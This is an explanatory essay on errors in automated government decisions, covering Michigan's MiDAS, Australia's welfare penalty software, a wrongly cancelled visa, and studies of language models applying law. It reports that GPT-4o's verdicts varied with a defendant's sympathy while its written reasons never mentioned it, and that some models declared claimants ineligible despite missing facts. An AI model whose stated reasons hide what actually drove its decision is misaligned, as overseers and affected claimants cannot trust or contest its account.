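The best-known measure of the damage is a 93% error rate from an initial state review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state auditor's figure was similar but covered only the fraud findings that people appealed, of which 8% were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people have the most reason to appeal, so this sample probably exaggerates the error rate among all findings.

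Robert Charette reported a fuller count in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. The software made 40,195 findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Together these make about 44,000 false accusations, slightly more than Carr's 40,000. Findings with staff involvement were wrong far less often, though those cases may have differed from the others. Even so, with 44% of these findings wrong, the agency had no working safeguard.

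The agency changed MiDAS in 2015, and the state later refunded money it had wrongly taken. A federal lawsuit brought for the United Auto Workers union and others was settled in February 2017. In a separate class action, claimants sought damages for harm caused by the accusations, but a time limit excluded most of them. Under a 2019 ruling, only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could join (State of Michigan, 2022). In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages under the state constitution. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or about $6,700 each before legal costs, and most of the people MiDAS had accused received nothing from it.

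Agencies can also overcorrect. Bridge Michigan reports that the state gave Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, and that an audit found the agency had removed fraud controls from the old system during the pandemic.

### A change in the law that the software missed

Australians on unemployment payments have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other set tasks. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the scheme, private job agencies record the failures, and Services Australia, the successor of Human Services, decides on penalties. After five recorded failures and an interview, a person can enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment, after which the person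 has to reapply and wait four weeks.

Until 2022 the law said the government "must" end the payment if someone had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says parliament changed "must" to "may" from 8 April 2022. An officer then had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when the person had no excuse. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

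The software did not change, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure without an excuse, and no officer considered the new question. By July 2024 the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service.

DEWR believed the amendment only made the law match existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". Four days later DEWR repeated that nothing would change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further questions.

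This error affected every cancellation under the provision, and anyone who compared a single file with the Act would have found it. The agencies' quality checks did not make that comparison and mostly tested whether decisions followed guidance that contained the same mistake. The people affected could not easily have noticed it either, because their letters said they had no reasonable excuse and did not mention that an officer could have decided not to cancel.

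Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. DEWR did not announce the pause at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that seven months later, Services Australia was still warning people that another failure might end their payments.

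Two programming mistakes kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. DEWR's repairs in 2023 introduced a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

Another fault may have affected far more people. When someone's payment is suspended, they have four weeks to get back in touch before it ends, and the software started counting about two days early. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. Because that number is so much larger than 964, most of it presumably comes from these early cancellations. DEWR resumed this kind of cancellation on 26 October 2026 after changing the software, and expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027.

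### Mr D's bridging visa

A correct rule can also produce an unlawful decision if someone enters incomplete information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes "Mr D", a foreign citizen who lived in Australia with his wife and two children on a bridging visa, which lets people stay while the government considers another application. The Department of Home Affairs had refused him protection, and he appealed to the tribunal.

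The tribunal sent Mr D's case to one division and his family's to another. The first division overturned the refusal and told the department to reconsider. Three months later the other division said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D, because his case had already gone back to the department. Staff recorded only that the division had no jurisdiction. In October 2023 the software took this to mean that he had never made a valid appeal and automatically cancelled his visa.

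Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told Mr D to apply for a new visa, then rejected the application, wrongly saying that he had no valid protection claim awaiting a decision. It rejected his next application because nobody had set aside the cancellation, although the department could have done so itself. Mr D's employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months. When he complained, the department replied that it could not reconsider an application it had already decided and told him not to keep complaining. It granted his third application.

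The department held the document that proved the mistake, and an official could have read it in a few minutes. After the Ombudsman investigated, the department agreed to apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and review how it records tribunal decisions. These steps help Mr D and future applicants, but the Ombudsman did not ask the department to look for other people whose visas had ended after the same kind of entry. A search of its records might have found them.

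### How long correction took

The table sets these cases beside the earlier ones. "First warning" means the earliest known occasion on which someone questioned the practice.

| Case | Criteria | Start | First warning | Stop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Hand-coded | 2015 | 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019 | Refunds to 381,000 people, then settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
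| Dutch childcare repayments | Strict reading of written law | About 2012 | 2016, public advisory bodies | October 2019 | At least €30,000 promised to each parent wrongly accused of fraud |
| Dutch childcare risk model | Learned | April 2013 | By 2017, data protection authority | November 2019 | No decision on paying for biased selection by the end of 2024 |
| Swedish parental allowance model | Learned | By 2017 | 2018, supervisory body's study | Summer 2025 | None ordered |
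| Michigan fraud findings | Hand-coded | October 2013 | By 2015, lawsuits | August 2015 | Refunds, and $20 million for about 3,000 people |
| Targeted Compliance Framework (third-failure cancellations) | Hand-coded | April 2022 | April 2021, Services Australia | July 2024 | 604 people repaid by December 2025 |
| Mr D | Hand-coded, with an incomplete record | October 2023 | His lawyer's letter after the cancellation | Over two months later | New visa, and an apology agreed in 2025 |

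Hand-coded systems were not reliably quicker to correct. People inside government had questioned two of them before they began. The longest gap between a warning and the system being stopped, about seven years, did involve a learned model. The Swedish agency could keep insisting that selection harmed nobody, which is harder to argue about a wrong debt. But the table includes only errors that became public, so it would omit a mistake that an agency found in its own model and fixed within a week.

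### Officials as the safeguard

Agencies often answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check the result. This safeguard fails if officials show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists also worry about selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 citizens and 100 foreigners. If officials catch 60 of the mistakes about citizens but only 30 of those about foreigners, 40 citizens and 70 foreigners remain wrongly flagged, even though the model made the same number of mistakes about each group.

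Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made hypothetical decisions about school teachers' contracts, using a rating from either an algorithm or a human expert and other information that cast doubt on it. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the larger experiment, however, they showed selective adherence by following a negative rating more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

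A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare scandal, which had just broken, made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, which is plausible, the effect may fade. The experiment also shows only that people do not trust an algorithm more than an expert. They might still check both too little, especially on the fiftieth file of the day.

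In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

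Australian officers also corrected many mistakes when they could gather new facts. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that job agencies had reported against people in the penalty zone, and overturned 27% of them after speaking to the person. Common reasons were illness and confusion about what the person had to do. Yet the same officers did nothing about the unlawful cancellations, because the system never gave them that decision to make. Mr D's case shows that having the facts isn't enough if officials do not think it is their job to look at them.

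In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they ask people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He also argues that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the official overseeing the algorithm. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

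The child-abuse study suggests that Green's view of human ability is somewhat too gloomy, but his demand for evidence is sound, and DEWR could meet it. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Duggan, promises that people will take part in key decisions before the most severe penalties return. If the department then published how often officers found no excuse but still chose not to cancel a payment, outsiders could judge whether the discretion was real. A rate near zero over thousands of cases would suggest it was not.

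Institutional checks can also fail. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR to issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for digital decisions, but more than four years later it is still a draft.

### What makes errors easier to undo

Random samples are the best way to find errors that nobody complains about, but reviewers have to check the decisions against the law. Comparing one Australian cancellation with the amended Act would have revealed the fault, but checking against the department's own guidance would have missed it however many cases were sampled. The Ombudsman's general advice is to test a system against the legislation whenever someone modifies it. A change in the law should also prompt a test, because in this case nobody had modified the system.

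Logs make it possible to trace an error to the people it affected. In MiDAS, the word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that the software had completed that stage alone, and an edit to the file showed that an employee had been involved. Such records can be used to separate the findings that involved staff from those that did not. For a learned model, the agency would also need to keep the version of the model, the facts it used and the score. Otherwise it could not tell, after refitting, whom the old version had flagged. Mr D's record shows that a log must also include reasons, because "no jurisdiction" meant something different once the explanation was missing.

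When an agency finds a fault, it should reopen every affected case, including those whose appeal deadlines have passed. Deadlines are based on the assumption that people knew about the decision and could see what was wrong with it. That was true of few of the people MiDAS accused, and it was not true of the Australians whose letters did not mention the officer's discretion. Waiting for appeals would also favour people who can find a lawyer.

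The last step is repayment. The Australian government refunded Robodebts without making people apply, and about three times as many people received refunds as later registered for compensation. The two groups had different entitlements, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that requiring people to apply can leave many of them out.

DEWR itself reviewed the case of each of the 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. It recommended repayment only where it judged that an officer using the new discretion would not have cancelled them. By December 2025 it had repaid 604 people an average of A$1,445, roughly four weeks' benefit. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to claim for those costs separately.

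The department's reasoning has some logic, since a person whom an officer would lawfully have cut off lost nothing through the error. But nobody had exercised the discretion at the time, so DEWR was guessing what an officer would have decided from records up to three years old. The Ombudsman found it unfair to make people produce old evidence to dispute the result. Paying the remaining 300 or so people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000. Some of that would have gone to people who were not owed it, but paying everyone would have spared the others a second dispute with the department.

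The government requires people in the much larger group whose cancellations were discovered later to apply for compensation by filling in a form. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says the department is using its own data to invite the people most likely to qualify, starting in October 2026. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, but claims for further losses above A$250 require evidence, such as rent statements or medical reports, of events that may date from 2020. If the department can identify whom the software cut off early, it can probably also calculate the benefit they missed, and it could pay that part without waiting for a form.

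## Language models that apply the written rule

The systems described so far either apply criteria that programmers coded or learn their criteria from past cases. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. An office can instead give it the statute, the guideline and Marta's file, and ask for a decision with reasons. The model has learned how to read a rule and match it to facts, while the €1,200 limit stays in Article 4, where parliament can amend it and Marta can read it.

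Critics of Rotterdam's model could object that nobody had enacted its criteria. A language model can be instructed to apply the enacted criteria. The open questions are whether it applies them correctly and who decides what they mean when the wording allows more than one interpretation.

### A test that judges had already taken

In 2017 and 2018, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented lawsuit about a car accident. The court had already valued the injured passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case materials to OpenAI's GPT-5.

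The experiment varied three things. Half the versions placed the court in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others placed it in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both people lived. The designers also swapped the accident state and the home state, and made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times on GPT-5.

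GPT-5 chose the expected state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% applied it when 46% would have done so under the law. Averaged over the four versions of each, the judges followed the rule about 77% of the time and the standard about 45%.

The result under the Wyoming rule is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a clear text. Its perfect score under South Dakota's standard is harder to interpret, because it partly measures agreement with the designers' reading of that standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the judges' departures were all errors, since the standard also lists other factors, including the place of injury. One judge chose Kansas because the passenger was treated there and the car came from a Kansas rental firm.

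Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 90% and its GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard but never the rule, because it applied the law of the shared home state even when the papers told it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In an office that relied on that model, the written rule would have had no effect. Posner and Saran also cite a study in which some models answered up to half of the legal questions inconsistently when researchers repeated them word for word.

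### The case for departing from precedent

An earlier experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. In different versions of the case, the precedent supported either upholding or overturning the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o's verdicts followed the precedent, and the defendant's attitude made no significant difference. The judges' verdicts followed the defendant's attitude, and the precedent made no significant difference. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. The students' verdicts were much like GPT-4o's.

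Posner and Saran see the resemblance to students as a reason for caution. Experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, and this may be a strength. Posner and Saran suggest using AI for low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, and allowing human judges to review the outcome.

Departures are sometimes unwise. The Dutch official who refused a student money after seeing his car also departed from an even-handed approach. But the childcare scandal supports the warning. Precedent required the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when the judges changed their minds after years of applying it. Before then, a model that followed precedent perfectly would have reclaimed €9,600 from Yara every time the office ran it.

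### Deciding without the necessary facts

The judges and GPT-5 received findings of fact and arguments from both sides, but a benefits office usually has to find the facts itself. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department to test whether AI systems notice when a file is incomplete. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance and gave every system the relevant law and official guidance. In 56% of the questions they left out one to four necessary facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive".

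| System | Correct on complete cases | Correct on cases with missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 with stricter instructions | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, the researchers' checklist method | 89% | 89% |

The first four systems averaged 15% on the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 such cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Michigan's software made a similar error when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Telling GPT 5.2 to withhold an answer when facts were missing solved that problem, but it then also withheld answers in cases it could have decided.

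In SPEC, one copy of the model lists everything the law requires, a second checks each item against the file and quotes the passage that satisfies it, and a third reviews their work. The system decides only if no critical item is missing. For Daniel's Robodebt file, the list would include his income in each fortnight he was on benefit. The file contains only an annual total of A$16,900, so the second copy should mark that item as missing and the system should ask for payslips instead of raising a debt.

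SPEC ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 8% without it, so the improvement came from the procedure, not a stronger model. But Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts, and real files also contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. Newer models may do better without SPEC, but the paper cites a separate benchmark in which larger models were no better at declining to answer.

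### Rigid and unsupported judgments

A model can also go wrong with all the facts in front of it, either by applying the statute without regard to circumstances or by relying on grounds the law does not support. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, measured both kinds of failure on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment, a rigid one and an unsupported one. The researchers then recorded which of the three each model's outcome came closest to, in 128 test cases:

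| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |

The three commercial models at the top came close to matching the courts. Their errors tended towards rigidity, though GPT-5.6 made only eight, too few to establish a pattern. Qwen is a smaller model that anyone can download, which could attract an agency that wants to keep its files on its own computers. Its errors tended towards relying on unsupported grounds, a serious fault in an office that may act only on the basis of law. Qwen matched the court in 109 cases when the researchers had it establish each element of the offence separately before judging.

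These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the recordings came from concluded, public cases that some models may have seen in training. The researchers reduced this risk by changing the participants' names and withholding the outcomes. Sentencing also differs from most welfare decisions in how much discretion it leaves to the judge.

### Summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office uses language models to prepare decisions but not to make them. One tool summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Another finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries. Both run on GPT-4o.

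In pilots in 2024, caseworkers saved 23 minutes per case reviewing transcripts when they had AI summaries, and 37 minutes on country research when they had an AI search tool, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A sample of decisions was of similar quality with and without the tools. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison covers only screened summaries. The pilots were also small, and staff recorded their own times. Only 26 people answered the survey about the summaries after the first phase, and 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

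The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool reached them in April 2026. After that, the department checked only a sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that experts reviewed 203 summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of these, 22% failed a first check. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed, or 15% of the whole sample. It is unclear what counted as a failure, so these rates may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%. If the sample was representative, even the 15% rate implies about 10,000 faulty summaries in four months.

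These figures come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants AI banned from immigration decisions. The report found that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tools, has no quality control for the search tool's text and plans no independent audit. The group called for the department to suspend both tools. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information but has not confirmed an inspection.

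The department's reply does not address how a summary can shape a decision. Suppose an applicant first dates her arrest to 2019 and then corrects herself to 2018. If the summary keeps only the first date, her documents will seem to contradict her, and a caseworker may doubt the rest of her story. She cannot correct the summary if she does not know it exists. Because a caseworker signs the decision, the UK's safeguards for automated decisions probably do not help her. References to the transcript would have let a caseworker find the correction quickly, but the pilot summaries had none.

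The time savings do not yet appear in national figures. By the group's calculation, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period of 2025, and the wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Many other things affect those numbers, so they do not show that the tools slowed decisions.

### Prior authorisation in Medicare

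Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, has been running a pilot in six states since January 2026. Companies in the pilot use AI to check whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's written coverage rules. The agency that runs Medicare announced that a clinician would have to confirm each refusal. It described the technology broadly as AI and machine learning, so it may not all be language models.

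The companies receive a share of the money saved on treatments that they find do not qualify, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share were 10%, refusing a $10,000 treatment would earn a company up to $1,000, while approving it would earn nothing. Medicare's basic legal test, that care must be "reasonable and necessary", is a standard, so reviewers can apply it more strictly without any change to its wording. The Dutch benefits office had a similar incentive when it had to recover enough money to pay for its own anti-fraud work. Agreement between the software and the clinicians would be weak evidence that the refusals are right, since a company that gains from refusals may run the software and employ the clinicians. Successful appeals, and blind reviews by doctors with no stake in the savings, would be better evidence of whether the refusals are right.

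### Whether the reasons explain the result

A language model can write a full refusal letter, with an article number and a paragraph on the facts. Marta could dispute such a letter in the ordinary way, but it may not describe how the model reached the result.

In a small demonstration in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes verdict as a legal scholar instead of a judge, and its answers began to vary with how sympathetic the defendant was. Neither its written reasons nor the human judges' mentioned sympathy, so an office cannot rely on written reasons from a model or a judge to prove that nationality or sex played no part in a decision.

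An agency can test for such influences the way Lighthouse tested Rotterdam's model, by running the same files twice and changing only one characteristic, such as nationality.

Hidden influences on a model's decision matter less when the model applies a written rule. If the limit is €1,200 and Marta received €2,000, the refusal is correct whatever led the model to it. Under the "reasonable needs" test, a fact the model doesn't mention could change the decision while its stated reasons still looked sound.

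### Checking reasons against coded rules

One way to catch bad reasons is to have software check them against the written rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They had a language model translate the programme's rules, and the reason the agency gave in each case, into logical formulas. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then looked for contradictions and identified the rules involved.

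In one case the agency ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He received $728.11 a month from his job and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total, $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit, so the solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction with the income rule.

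In a test on 50 real cases and 50 copies with the outcome reversed, the system judged about 98% correctly. A reversed outcome is easy to spot, but the man's hearing record shows a harder kind of error. The programme had two income limits for a household of one, $1,354 and $2,082, depending on the claimant's category. For someone with $1,800 a month, "your income exceeds the limit" would be right under the lower limit and wrong under the higher one. The solver could catch that mistake only if someone had coded the categories correctly and the file recorded the claimant's actual category.

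Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say the check tests whether a reason fits the law, not whether the decision was right. They also accept that formulas cannot fully capture standards and discretion. But a lawyer can compare each formula with the provision it came from, as Civio wanted to do with BOSCO's code.

### Which earlier problems remain

An office that uses a language model to apply a clear rule does not have to choose a training target. It could also apply a change in the law by editing the text it supplies, for example from "must" to "may", without reprogramming anything. In the experiment, GPT-5 applied Kansas's damages cap because the papers still contained it, although the state's highest court had struck it down in 2019. This approach would have helped the Australians whose payments were unlawfully cancelled only if the department had supplied the amended Act instead of its own mistaken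 guidance.

Standards such as "reasonable needs" still raise the question of who has the authority to interpret them. If a model applies the phrase to every freelancer as meaning that January's €2,000 must last until April, the result is in effect a rule that nobody adopted. The office could publish that interpretation as a guideline and defend it, or leave the judgment to an official.

In practice, the choice of model and its instructions also become part of the law. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all from the same company, scored 90%, 50% and 100% on the same lawsuit, so a routine upgrade could change who gets paid. An agency can keep using one version and test any replacement on already decided cases before switching. It can also publish its instructions, which Open Rights Group says the Home Office has refused to do for its asylum tools.

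A language model also cannot correct a bad record, however well it reads. Mr D's file contained the entry "no jurisdiction" without the reason, and a model given only that entry could have cancelled his visa too in a well-written letter. A claimant who finds the mistake in such a letter still needs an official with the power to change the result.

For Marta's monthly rule, ordinary code would do the arithmetic more cheaply and give the same answer every time. A language model would be more useful for reading her invoices and bank statements, quoting the line that shows each payment, and listing what is missing.
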